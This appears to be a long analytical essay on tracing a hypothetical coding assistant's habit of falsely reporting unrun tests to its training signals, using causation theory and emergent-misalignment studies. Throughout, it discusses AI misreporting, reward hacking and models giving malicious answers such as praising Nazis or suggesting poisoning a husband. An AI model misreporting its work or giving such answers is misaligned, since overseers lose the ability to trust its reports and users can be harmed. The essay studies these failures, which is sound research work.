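Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, sets out the definition as three conditions. In words, they are roughly these:

- The cause and the effect both occurred.
- There is some way of fixing the variables outside the process from cause to effect so that the effect depends on the cause. With those variables fixed, the effect must still occur when the cause does, even if one also returns any of the steps in the process to the values they really had.
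- The cause contains no superfluous parts.

To test D, we fix G at 0, its actual value. The failure then occurs with D present and disappears with D removed, because removing D makes T equal to 0. So D is an actual cause. R makes a difference only if the model had not learned the habit from the transcripts, so to test R we set T to 0. The failure then depends on R. But R leads to the failure through G, and G was 0 in the original run. If we set G back to 0 while T is also 0, the failure no longer occurs even with R present. The second condition therefore rules R out, which is sensible because the model never learned anything from R.

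The overdetermination history changes only one equation, to G = R, which makes G equal 1 in the original run. If we suppose D was absent, the failure depends on R, and returning G to its actual value changes nothing. R therefore passes the test, and so does D.

The verdict depends on G, and the reruns provide no information about G's value in the original run. A simpler model with only D, R and F would have the equation "F = D or R" in both histories, so R would count as a cause under the definition even where D preempted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem in the bottle example, where a model that contains only Suzy's throw and the shattering gives the wrong answer and needs another variable for whether Billy's rock hit. Investigators could train with every combination of R and D, learn which combinations produce false reports, and still have only the simpler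 model.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Another approach, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, began in legal theory and is closer to how a reproduction works. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) attributes it to Hart and Honoré and credits Wright with developing it in detail. Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all occurred and were together sufficient for the effect, but would not have been sufficient without it. The test resembles Mackie's INUS conditions, but it applies directly to events that took place.

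Whether R passes the NESS test depends on what "sufficient" means, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* objects that the test does not define it. The rerun appears to show that R and its background conditions are a sufficient set, and the control shows that the set is not sufficient without R. Wright's own explanation, quoted in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), is that a set is sufficient when it fulfils every condition in the "if" part of a causal law. In the preemption history, R fails the test if the law for R includes the condition that the model's reports still vary, but passes if the investigator leaves that condition out.

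*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) distinguishes three grades of sufficiency and shows how much the definition of actual causation depends on which one is used. A setting is weakly sufficient for an effect if the effect follows whenever one imposes the setting and leaves everything else alone. It is directly sufficient if the effect follows whatever values one gives all the other variables. It is strongly sufficient if a chain of directly sufficient steps connects it to the effect. Each grade can apply to all possible contexts or only to the actual one, and "necessary" has two possible interpretations. This gives twelve candidate definitions of actual causation, although one is impossible to satisfy and several are equivalent.

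One candidate definition requires weak sufficiency across all contexts, and also that the setting would not be sufficient if the cause had a different value. In the preemption history, R meets both requirements, because the habit appears whether or not D is present when R is in training, but only if D is present when R is not. This definition would therefore make R a cause of a habit that the model did not learn from it. The definition that Beckers recommends requires strong sufficiency instead. The chain from R to the failure would have to pass through G, the step where the model learns the habit from the grader, and that step never happened. The chain from D through T is unbroken, so D counts as the cause.

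A reproduction is mainly evidence of weak sufficiency. The investigators add R, leave the rest of the training unchanged, and see the failure at the end. To establish the stronger relation, they would have to identify the steps between R and the failure and confirm that those steps occurred in the original run.

### Disagreement about overdetermination

The accounts disagree more when R and D both operated and either alone would have been enough. On Lewis's 1973 theory, neither is a cause, because the failure doesn't depend on either one, directly or through a chain of dependence. Lewis thought such cases were poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgments about them.

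Under the first two versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition, from 2001 and 2005, R and D are each a cause, because one can suppose that the other was absent. Under Halpern's modified version of 2015, one can hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Since D was present, changing R alone makes no difference, so the cause is R and D together. Halpern suggests treating a part of a cause as a cause, which largely removes the difference between the versions in practice. Beckers discusses a similar case of two matches and a forest fire. Under a stricter definition that Halpern and Pearl set aside, the pair of matches is a cause, but neither match is a cause by itself. Beckers also proves that the modified version is equivalent to one of the twelve NESS definitions and that the two earlier versions are equivalent to none of them.

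| Account | R, when D preempts it | R, when both suffice and operate |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's 1973 theory | not a cause, but neither is D | not a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | not a cause | a cause |
| Halpern's modified version, 2015 | not a cause | part of a cause, with D |
| Beckers's preferred definition | not a cause | a cause |

The disagreement in the last column matters less for an incident report than it may appear to. An investigator who knew that both processes had operated, and that either would have been enough, could report those facts without deciding whether to call R a cause. On all four accounts, a preempted R was not a cause, and preemption is the case an investigator can most easily miss after a successful rerun.

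### Chance and the backup that raised the risk

The equations above leave out chance. Even when chance is included, a cause can't be defined as whatever makes the effect more likely. A large set of reruns would show how much R increases the probability of the failure, but that wouldn't settle whether R caused the original failure. Fenton-Glynn uses an example from the world of *The Godfather* to explain why.

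Two crime bosses, Corleone and Barzini, independently order the murder of a police chief. Corleone's man Sonny will arrive first. He shoots with probability 0.9, and if he shoots, he kills with probability 0.5. Barzini's man Turk gets a chance only if Sonny doesn't shoot. In that case Turk shoots with probability 0.9 and kills with probability 0.9. With both orders in place, the probability of the chief's death is

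0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.531

Sonny ends up shooting and killing the chief, and Turk never fires. Barzini's order raised the probability of the chief's death from 0.45 to 0.531 but did not cause it. Corleone's order caused the death even though it lowered the probability from 0.81 to 0.531. Without that order, Turk, a far better marksman than Sonny, would have had the first chance to shoot.

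The same thing can happen in training. Suppose D installs the habit of false reports in 70% of training runs, and R installs it in 80% of the runs in which D fails to. Adding R would then raise the share of runs that end with the habit from 70% to 94%. Many reruns could establish beyond reasonable doubt that R makes the failure more likely. But the habit would have come from D in 70 of every 94 runs that end with it, or about three in four. Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and rule out a signal as the cause because it lowers the failure rate across reruns, even though it produced the failure in the original run.

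Fenton-Glynn keeps the structure of Halpern and Pearl's definition but replaces dependence with an increase in probability. Given that Turk didn't shoot, Corleone's order raises the probability of death from about zero to 0.45, and it still raises the probability if we add that Sonny shot. Barzini's order raises the probability only if we suppose that Sonny didn't shoot, and that increase disappears once we add the fact that Turk didn't shoot either. Similarly, R's effect on the overall risk disappears if the original model had learned nothing from R. The solution is persuasive, but it again requires information about the steps in the run that failed, which more reruns cannot supply.

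### The foam test and the loss of Columbia

Investigators outside AI have faced the same gap. The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. About 82 seconds after its launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Some NASA engineers doubted that something so light could have broken the hard panels on the wing's front edge.

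The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report describes tests of whether foam could have opened a hole in the shuttle's wing. Engineers used a gas gun to fire foam of roughly the estimated size and speed at a panel from another shuttle, and it made a hole about 16 inches across. An earlier shot at a different panel had only cracked it. The tests were reproductions in the sense used for training runs, since they used different hardware and estimated conditions. They showed that foam could open the wing. The tests alone did not rule out that Columbia's foam bounced off harmlessly and a piece of orbital debris made the fatal hole days later.

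The board used other evidence to argue that the foam had breached the wing. Launch film showed that the foam hit the lower part of the wing's front edge, near panel 8. A data recorder recovered from the wreckage showed that the first abnormal reading from sensors inside the wing during re-entry came from behind panel 9, next to panel 8. Wreckage from the same area had unusually heavy erosion and deposits of melted metal, as expected if hot gas had entered there. Separate analyses of the heating and of the forces on the shuttle also pointed to a breach in that part of the wing.

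Radar records showed an object drifting away from the shuttle on the second day of the flight, and later tests found that a fragment of the wing's front edge could have produced the same signals. The tests could not identify the object with certainty, but the evidence fits damage at launch better than damage late in the mission.

The film, the sensor readings and the wreckage all came from Columbia's own flight, and they agreed on the location. They made it hard to believe that the foam strike was harmless and that an unrelated hole then opened in the same few feet of wing. The impact test still mattered because it removed the main reason for doubting that foam could have made the hole. For the coding assistant, the closest equivalents to the film, readings and wreckage would be reward logs showing that R's scores counted and checkpoints showing that the false reports began to increase only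 afterwards.

### When a general cause is enough

When a company screens future training, it should fix R if R can teach a model to make false reports, whether or not R caused the original failure. A grader that produces false reports in a realistic rerun is a hazard even if it has not yet done damage. In the preemption history, a company that correctly blamed D and removed only D would get the failure again, because D would no longer preempt R. To prevent the next failure, the company has to identify every signal that is sufficient under the conditions of the next run, including any that had no effect in the last one.

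The objection is weaker when the company has to repair the model it has already released. One option is to go back to the last checkpoint before R and repeat the reinforcement learning with a better grader. That checkpoint is free of the habit if R created it, but if D did, the company will pay to retrain a model that already has the problem. Engineers could instead train the habit away without knowing where it came from, and this may well work for false test reports. But 5,000 transcripts from an earlier model could have passed on other bad habits that nobody has measured, and the company has a reason to look for them only if it knows that D had an effect on this model.

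The company may also have used D to train other assistants that never encountered R. A general finding about R gives the company no reason to check those assistants.

To repair the failure, investigators also need to say what they are comparing R with. Fenton-Glynn gives the example of a doctor who administers two doses of a medicine when one would have been enough. Giving two doses rather than none caused the patient to recover, but giving two rather than one did not. Similarly, using R rather than no grader may have caused the false reports, even if using R at full weight rather than half weight made no difference. An engineer who is told only that R caused the false reports might halve its weight and expect them to stop.

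## How different training can produce the same behavior

The four histories of the coding assistant are based on the assumption that R and D, which work differently, can each make a model habitually report tests it never ran. Such convergence is called equifinality, and experiments on language models have produced examples of it.

### Equifinality

Equifinality means that different starting points or paths lead to the same end state. The term goes back to the biologist Hans Driesch. In the 1890s he separated the two cells of a sea urchin embryo after its first division, and each grew into a complete but smaller larva. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy later made equifinality a principle of his general systems theory. In his account, initial conditions determine the final state of a closed system, but open systems such as organisms, which exchange matter and energy with their surroundings,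 can reach the same state from many beginnings.

Earth scientists use "equifinality" in two senses. In process equifinality, different processes produce similar results, as when two landforms look alike but have different origins. In model equifinality, several simulations match the available measurements equally well, so scientists cannot tell which one is right. An AI investigation can face both problems. If R and D can each produce false reports, that is a fact about training, and better records won't change it. The evidence may also fit R and D equally well, but that depends on what the investigators have collected, and they can often collect more.

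A habit is equifinal if R produces it in one training run and D produces it in another, even if no run ever contained both. In overdetermination, by contrast, several sufficient causes operate in the same case. Equifinality makes it hard to work out a model's training from its behavior. Developmental psychologists use the converse term, multifinality, when one starting point leads to different outcomes. For example, Feng and colleagues trained models repeatedly with one recipe, and the models differed widely in how often they admitted a failure. Multifinality makes it hard to predict a model's behavior from its training.

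### Signals, order and inheritance

Different training signals can teach a model the same behavior. The closest published comparison to R and D is in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers that a model had written, so GPT-4o learned by imitation, as the assistant would have from D. They also trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that scored incorrect answers higher, which is closer to R. Both methods produced models that gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to the training. Because a score contains much less information than a written answer, the researchers took the reinforcement learning result as a sign that training can reach the behavior easily, perhaps because the model already represents it. They used a different model for each method, so the results don't show which kind of signal is stronger.

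The company might also have applied the same signals in a different order, using D after the reinforcement learning instead of before it, and still ended up with 12% false reports. There is little direct evidence about order, but the same OpenAI study contains a related result. After training GPT-4o on insecure code, the researchers trained it on secure code, and within 35 steps its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, almost the same as that of a model never trained on insecure code. If the insecure code had come last, the model would presumably have ended up misaligned, so investigators can't assume that order doesn't matter.

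Such quick recoveries may be partly an artifact of differences in response length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that misalignment disappeared after a few good examples, but it attributes most of this to those differences. Once the lengths were evened out, models could be moved into misalignment and back repeatedly.

A model can also inherit a habit from data that an earlier model wrote, as OpenAI suspects happened with the goblins. Suppose the model that wrote the transcripts in D had learned to overclaim from an older grader much like R. The assistant's false reports would then trace back to rewards from a grader that never scored the assistant. It would be true that D caused the false reports, and also that a grader that rewards confident reports caused them, even though R itself might have had no effect. An incident report should therefore name the particular grader as well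 as its type.

### Misalignment from insecure code and bad advice

The strongest evidence that different training can produce the same behavior in language models comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers have produced it with training datasets that look very different from one another.

Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI found the effect by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, each pairing a programming request with code that had a security flaw. Nothing in the data labeled the code as insecure. They asked the model unrelated questions, such as what its wish was. On a selection of questions, it gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time. For example, it praised the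 Nazis and told someone who was fed up with her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. On a larger group of questions, the rate was 5.9%. GPT-4o without this training almost never gave such answers.

The effect varied with the model and the amount of training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it less often, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code. Some openly available models showed it too. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler and want to harm humans* reports that models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment.

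Betley's team then replaced the code with sequences of numbers with sinister associations, including 666, 911 and 1488. When they asked the resulting model how to make money quickly, it answered, "Scam, steal, lie, cheat, manipulate." This shows that training on number sequences can have the same effect, but Quanta Magazine doesn't report how often the model gave such answers.

Edward Turner and colleagues at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. The models gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a model with 14 billion parameters reached this rate while 99% of its answers were coherent. It also reports that Turner's team experimented with models as small as half a billion parameters. Quanta Magazine compares the 40% with the 5.9% for insecure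 code, but the two results come from different models as well as different data.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained separate copies of the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. The misalignment rates were 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7%, respectively. The medical and sports rates are so close that someone who saw only those two numbers couldn't tell which model had which training.

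OpenAI researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics, and trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers to them. Incorrect answers in every field produced broad misalignment to a similar degree, while correct answers to the same questions did not. Reward hacking can also lead to broad misalignment in some conditions. An investigator who finds a broadly misaligned model therefore has many possible origins to consider, and the misalignment rate does little to narrow them down.

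### How the choice of questions affects the rates

The gap between 20% and 5.9% shows how much the reported rate depends on the questions. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes the two main question files from the original work. One has 24 prompts, including versions that ask for the answer in a data format or a code template. The other has 48 preregistered questions on subjects such as medical advice and users in distress. Many later studies use only eight hand-picked questions. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

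Whether a model counts as dangerous also depends on the cutoff. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses all 72 questions and calls a model dangerous if its rate exceeds 6%. By that standard, GPT-4o would be dangerous at its 20% rate but would narrowly pass at its 5.9% rate, although both rates describe the same model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, found that rates change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold.

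The usual test for emergent misalignment can also produce false positives. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, distinguish three ways a model can generalize from training data such as risky financial advice. It may give such advice when a user asks about money, as it was trained to do. It may bring up risky investments when an open question leaves room for them, such as what its wish is. Or it may become hostile to people in general. They argue that only the last is emergent misalignment, but that the usual test counts all three. When they trained a small model on harmless fiction, it answered a practical question about scuba diving with a rambling story, and the judge marked the answer as misaligned. They then revised the judge to take the training data into account and discount such cases, and the measured rates of misalignment fell.

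Betley replied that his team had repeatedly revised its instructions for the judge and checked by hand that they worked for GPT-4o. The judge had a separate label for answers that contained only unrelated code. He also distinguished between whether emergent misalignment exists and how strong it is. Reporting 15% when the true rate is 5% does not much affect the first question, but it can ruin a comparison between models. This distinction is sound, and it limits how much the criticism weakens the case for equifinality. Researchers can show that several kinds of data lead to the same behavior if each produces some genuine cases, but they need comparable rates to say which kind is the more likely source of a particular failure.

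Another objection is that Turner's team got higher rates because its training data, like the test, consist of people asking for advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this by rewriting datasets in another format while keeping their content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into computer functions that returned the same advice. Models trained on the code versions were misaligned much less often, with an average drop of 52.5%. Turner's team still considers the jump between subjects large, because the models went from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting pyramid schemes and murder. Both points seem right, since the models do generalize across subjects, but the format of the training data accounts for a good part of the rate.

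### Whether different paths leave different internal marks

Two kinds of training that produce the same behavior might still change the model's internal workings differently, in which case investigators could look inside the failed model to find out which training it had. The early evidence was discouraging. OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into millions of separate features, many of which people can interpret. They found that a "toxic persona" feature was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, whether the training data had been insecure code or bad advice. Strengthening this feature in ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

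Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features raised misalignment in well-behaved models to as much as 62%. They traced the features to web pages of the kind used in pretraining and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that fine-tuning on quite different data can strengthen something the model had already learned in pretraining.

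Attention heads are the components with which a model draws information from earlier parts of a text. Haseeb and Tahir ranked the heads in each of their three models by their contribution to misalignment, and three of the top five were the same in all the models. The researchers then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output from the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing five heads |
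|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% |

Replacing random heads in the same layers had less effect. When the researchers transferred the activity of the shared heads from one model to another, the effects were partly interchangeable.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers a possible reason for the convergence. A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without otherwise changing, but the researchers could produce this narrow result only by adding a penalty to the training. General misalignment fitted the training data better and survived small disturbances better, so ordinary training tends to produce it.

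Suppose the investigators of the coding assistant find that a feature for unfounded confidence is unusually active in both the original model and the rerun with R. This match is evidence that R was responsible only to the extent that D would have been less likely to produce it. If training on D strengthens the same feature, they would have found the same match had D been responsible. They cannot estimate how strongly the match supports R without knowing what D does to the model's internals.

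However, the convergence is incomplete. In 2025, Soligo's team reported that the internal direction separating misaligned from aligned answers is nearly the same whatever the training data. Most of their cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, were above 0.8. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of datasets. In one model, Olmo 3.1, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Deleting the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, when it should have lowered it if both models shared that direction. Deleting the medical model's own direction lowered misalignment to 1.3%.

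By contrast, an earlier paper, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), found a strong similarity between one of the main directions for insecure code and the main direction for toxic text. The two findings may be compatible, because Giordani compared several directions for each dataset and Li and colleagues compared one. Two kinds of training could share a component without sharing the largest one. OpenAI's results also fit partial convergence. Its misaligned models shared the toxic persona feature, but their other active features varied with the dataset, and the model trained on insecure code was the most unusual.

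The features that vary are the ones useful to an investigator. A difference between the original model's internals and the rerun's may count against a suspect if it is larger than the differences between repeated runs with the same suspect.

### Whether the description is too coarse

A skeptic could argue that different kinds of training seem to produce the same behavior only because the behavior is described vaguely. Many illnesses cause a fever, but far fewer cause a fever with a particular rash on the third day. Likewise, many kinds of training may produce a model that "gives misaligned answers", but only one of them might fit a detailed description of which answers the model gives, when it gives them and how it words them.

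Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide the best test of this so far. They trained each of eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. For each behavior, they calculated the increase in its rate as a share of the largest possible increase:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

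A rise from 50% to 60%, for example, is a shift of 0.2. Among the 1,317 pairs of trained models that had identical rates on the eight standard questions, the typical pair had a gap of 0.28 on the behavior where the two models differed most. Testing a single model on different samples of questions gave a gap of only 0.07, so most of the difference was real. The standard questions sometimes failed to detect a change at all. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of 0% on those questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

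These results support the skeptic, though less strongly than they first appear to. The paired models could differ in their starting model as well as their data, so the data may not account for the whole gap. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much the profile would change with another seed.

OpenAI's profiles are more directly comparable because all the models started as GPT-4o. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Models trained on subtly wrong advice were also less likely to recommend something illegal or answer absurdly than models trained on obviously wrong advice.

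The circumstances of a failure can also give evidence of its origin. Li and colleagues measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data, using the model's internal activity before the harmful training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trained models gave more malicious answers to the closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. If this holds for other habits learned by imitation, a model's failures should cluster around tasks that resemble the training data that caused them. The researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning, so the finding is more relevant to D than to R.

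For the coding assistant, the two suspects lead to different predictions.

| Aspect of the failure | If R produced it | If D produced it |
|---|---|---|
| When it occurs | on many kinds of task | mostly on tasks like those in the transcripts |
| Wording | confident in varied ways | phrases typical of the earlier model |
| Side effects | unfounded confidence about other things, such as speed or security | other habits of the earlier model |

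The investigators already have the model from the rerun with R, so they can easily check the predictions in the middle column. If that model also claims, without measuring, that its code is fast, and the released assistant doesn't, then it is less likely that R gave the assistant its habit of false reports, unless later training removed the speed claims but not the false reports.

The wording is harder to interpret. Suppose the earlier model often finished with "all green, ready to merge", and the assistant uses the same odd phrase in most of its false reports. This would be strong evidence that the assistant learned something from D. But it could have picked up the phrase from D and used it only after real tests, until R began to reward it for sounding confident whether or not the tests had run. The absence of the phrase would be weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning can erase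 wording that nobody meant to change, as it did to the stock phrase in some of Feng and colleagues' runs.

### Where finer description stops helping

More detail helps distinguish training paths only while behavior varies more between paths than within each one. Some details of a model's behavior are extremely unstable. Li and colleagues added random text fragments to the end of eight questions, which left their meaning largely unchanged. The average malice score of the answers to the same question varied by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale. An investigator who compares two models on a handful of exact prompts could easily mistake such variation for a sign of different training.

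Profiles also become less distinctive when a failure is very common. Domingues and colleagues found the largest differences between models with low or moderate misalignment rates. Among five models with rates between 45% and 48%, the profiles overlapped substantially, perhaps because models that misbehave in most ways can differ in only a few. The coding assistant's rate of false reports is 12%, so its profile could be more distinctive.

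If investigators keep adding detail to what a rerun must match, they will eventually rule out every suspected cause, including the right one. Even repeating the original training with a new seed would not reproduce the exact wording of every report. Investigators need features that stay the same when they repeat the training with one suspected cause and change when they switch to the other. To find those features, they would have to train several models with R and several with D. So far they have one with R and none with D.

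## Whether the failure would have occurred without the signal

The investigators of the coding assistant have not yet tried the original training without R. Both of their reruns left out D, so neither shows what would have happened if the company had kept the transcripts and dropped only the grader. R was necessary for the failure in the original run if that run, continued without R but otherwise unchanged, would not have produced the failure. Lawyers call this but-for causation, and Lewis built his theory on the same kind of dependence. Investigators test for it with a removal run.

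### How a removal run works

Investigators restore the last checkpoint saved before the original run began to use the signal. They need the full training state as well as the weights, because the optimizer, which turns scores into changes to the weights, carries information over from earlier steps. They then repeat the rest of the training with several seeds, removing the signal but keeping the same tasks, software, other rewards and number of steps, and measure the failure as before.

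They also need a few runs from the same checkpoint with the signal left in. If the failure doesn't come back in those runs, either the restored setup differs from the original in a way that matters or the original run was a rare accident. The failure's absence from the removal runs would then be weak evidence about R.

The first rerun could not start from the checkpoint just before R because that checkpoint contains the effects of D. A removal run has to start from it, because D was part of the original run. The two experiments can give very different results for the same grader. Adding R to a model that never saw D raised false reports from 1% to 11%, a difference of ten percentage points. If taking R out of the original training lowers them only from 12% to 10%, R makes a difference of just two points when D is present, which is the setting that matters for necessity.

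### Removing R, D or both

Suppose the investigators train the missing model, with D and without R. They also repeat the run with R alone, because the earlier version counts as a removal run for D only if it used the original software and number of steps. The numbers are again invented.

| Removed from the original training | What remains | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | R and D | 12% |
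| R | D alone | 10% |
| D | R alone | 11% |
| R and D | neither | 1% |

The third row rules out two of the four possible histories, the bug and the shorter original run, because in either one, removing D would have ended the habit. Preemption and overdetermination remain possible.

Removing only one suspected cause is misleading here. With 1,000 tasks per model, the random choice of tasks can produce a gap of nearly three points between two models whose true rates are equal. An engineer who removes only R sees a drop of two points and concludes that R had nothing to do with the failure. A colleague who removes only D sees a drop of one point and concludes the same about D. Both are right that the cause they removed was not necessary, but wrong to infer that it was harmless. If each tells the company to look elsewhere, the company will keep both causes. Something similar may have happened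 with OpenAI's goblins, which returned after OpenAI had dropped the Nerdy personality.

Removing both suspected causes lowers the rate to 1%, which shows that the original training would not have produced the habit without at least one of them. If the rate had stayed near 10%, the investigators would have known to look for a third cause.

The four rates also show how much the two effects overlap. R alone adds ten points to the 1% and D alone adds nine, so both together would give 20% if the effects simply added up. The actual rate is 12%. Perhaps only about one task in eight has a feature that can lead the model to skip the tests, such as a long running time, and either R or D is enough to make it skip them on most of those tasks. If so, it makes little sense to ask how many of the eleven extra points are due to R. R accounts for ten of them if we add it first and two if we add it last. Averaging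 over the two orders gives R six points and D five, but no experiment in the table shows an effect of either size.

Relying on reproduction alone can also mislead investigators in the opposite case, where the failure requires both signals. Suppose the model needs D to learn the wording of a false report and R to make such reports a habit. Adding only one of them to a clean model would not reproduce the failure, so an investigator would rule out both, even though removing either from the original training would have prevented it.

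The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of suspects, from eight for three suspects to 1,024 for ten. Training with all of them, with none, with each one alone and with each one missing takes only 22 combinations for ten suspects. This finds any suspect that is sufficient alone and any that is necessary. It would miss three suspects if any two of them were enough, because one alone would not cause the failure and removing one would leave the other two.

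### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Each row of the table above describes one trained model. Chance in training can change the outcome, so investigators who can do more training runs will want to know the probability that R was necessary. Pearl defined this probability in 1999, and *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows how closely data can determine it.

Let F mean that a training run ends with the habit. Let F₁ mean that the run would end with the habit if it included R, and F₀ that it would do so if it did not. For any actual run, investigators normally observe only one of the two. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that a run which included R and failed would not have failed without R:

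PN = P(not F₀ | R and F)

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that a run which did not include R and did not fail would have failed with R:

PS = P(F₁ | not R and not F)

PN applies after a failure has occurred, so it is the probability an incident investigation needs. PS is more useful to a company that has a model without the failure and is considering adding R to its training.

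Suppose, in a variant of the example, that the investigators train 40 models with D in place and count a run as a failure if the finished model makes false reports on at least 5% of tasks. With R, 18 of 20 runs fail. Without R, 12 of 20 fail. The failure rates are p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.6. If R is assigned independently of the other causes of failure, and if R never prevents a failure, then

PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.9 = 0.33

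PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) = (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.75

In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, each with its own random choices, 60 fail without R. With R, the same 60 fail, and so do 30 others. Of the 90 failures with R, only 30 (one in three) would not have occurred without it. Of the 40 runs that avoid failure without R, 30 (three in four) fail with it. PS is lower than p₁ because p₁ also counts the 60 runs that would have failed anyway.

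Investigators can easily assign R independently in the reruns, because they decide which reruns include it. Making sure that the original run resembled the reruns is harder. The best way to make this likely is to start the reruns from a checkpoint of the original run.

The assumption that R never prevents a failure, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, is more doubtful. Reports that quote real test output may sound the most confident, so in some runs R could teach the model to run the tests. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024), which develops ways to estimate PN and PS from samples, also warns that this assumption may not hold in practice. Without it, the data only confine PN and PS to a range. When R raises the failure rate, Tian and Pearl's bounds are

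(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) ≤ PS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here they put PN between 0.33 and 0.44 and PS between 0.75 and 1. The table shows where the limits come from.

| Outcome of the run | If R never prevents the habit | If R prevents it as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Habit with or without R | 60 | 50 |
| Habit only with R | 30 | 40 |
| Habit only without R | 0 | 10 |
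| No habit either way | 10 | 0 |

Both columns give 90 failures with R and 60 without, so we cannot distinguish them by their failure rates. R was necessary for 30 of the 90 failures in one column and 40 in the other. Tian and Pearl show that narrowing these bounds requires further assumptions.

The upper limit for PN drops slightly, to 0.40, under the modest assumption that runs which would fail without R are at least as likely as the others to fail with it. At least 54 of the 100 runs would then fail with or without R, so R is necessary for at most 36 of the 90 failures. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds differently, by using what investigators know about how the variables influence one another.

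Feng and colleagues repeated training runs with the same seed and got identical models. Investigators could therefore train each seed once with R and once without it, and count the seeds that fail only without R. They could even do this with the original run's seed, whereas a doctor cannot return a patient to the same morning and withhold the drug. However, tiny changes in rounding also produced very different models in those experiments. If the failure vanishes when R is removed but returns when the computer splits the batches differently, the result for that seed is true but not very informative. Several seeds give a more stable answer.

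All these figures come from using 18 of 20 and 12 of 20 as exact rates, with no allowance for sampling error, which is considerable. If R made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in fifteen.

### General and specific causation in law

American courts face the same two questions in toxic tort cases, which are lawsuits over harm from chemicals, drugs and other hazardous products. The plaintiff usually has to prove that the substance can cause the disease (general causation) and that it caused this plaintiff's disease (specific causation). A reproduction is evidence of general causation. The claim that R caused the habit in the released assistant corresponds to specific causation.

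In civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that specific causation is more likely than not. Courts have often treated this standard as met when exposure more than doubles the risk of the disease, and Tian and Pearl explain why this rule makes sense. The relative risk, RR, is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, or p₁/p₀ in the notation above. If the two groups don't otherwise differ, PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, so a relative risk above 2 guarantees a PN above one half.

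In the variant with 40 runs, the relative risk is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and even the upper limit for PN is below one half, so by this standard R was probably not a but-for cause. If the investigators had instead used models trained without D, and 17 of 20 had failed with R and 1 of 20 without it, the relative risk would have been 17 and PN at least 0.94. That figure would be correct for a model trained without D, but it would have misled a jury about the model that actually failed, which was trained with D.

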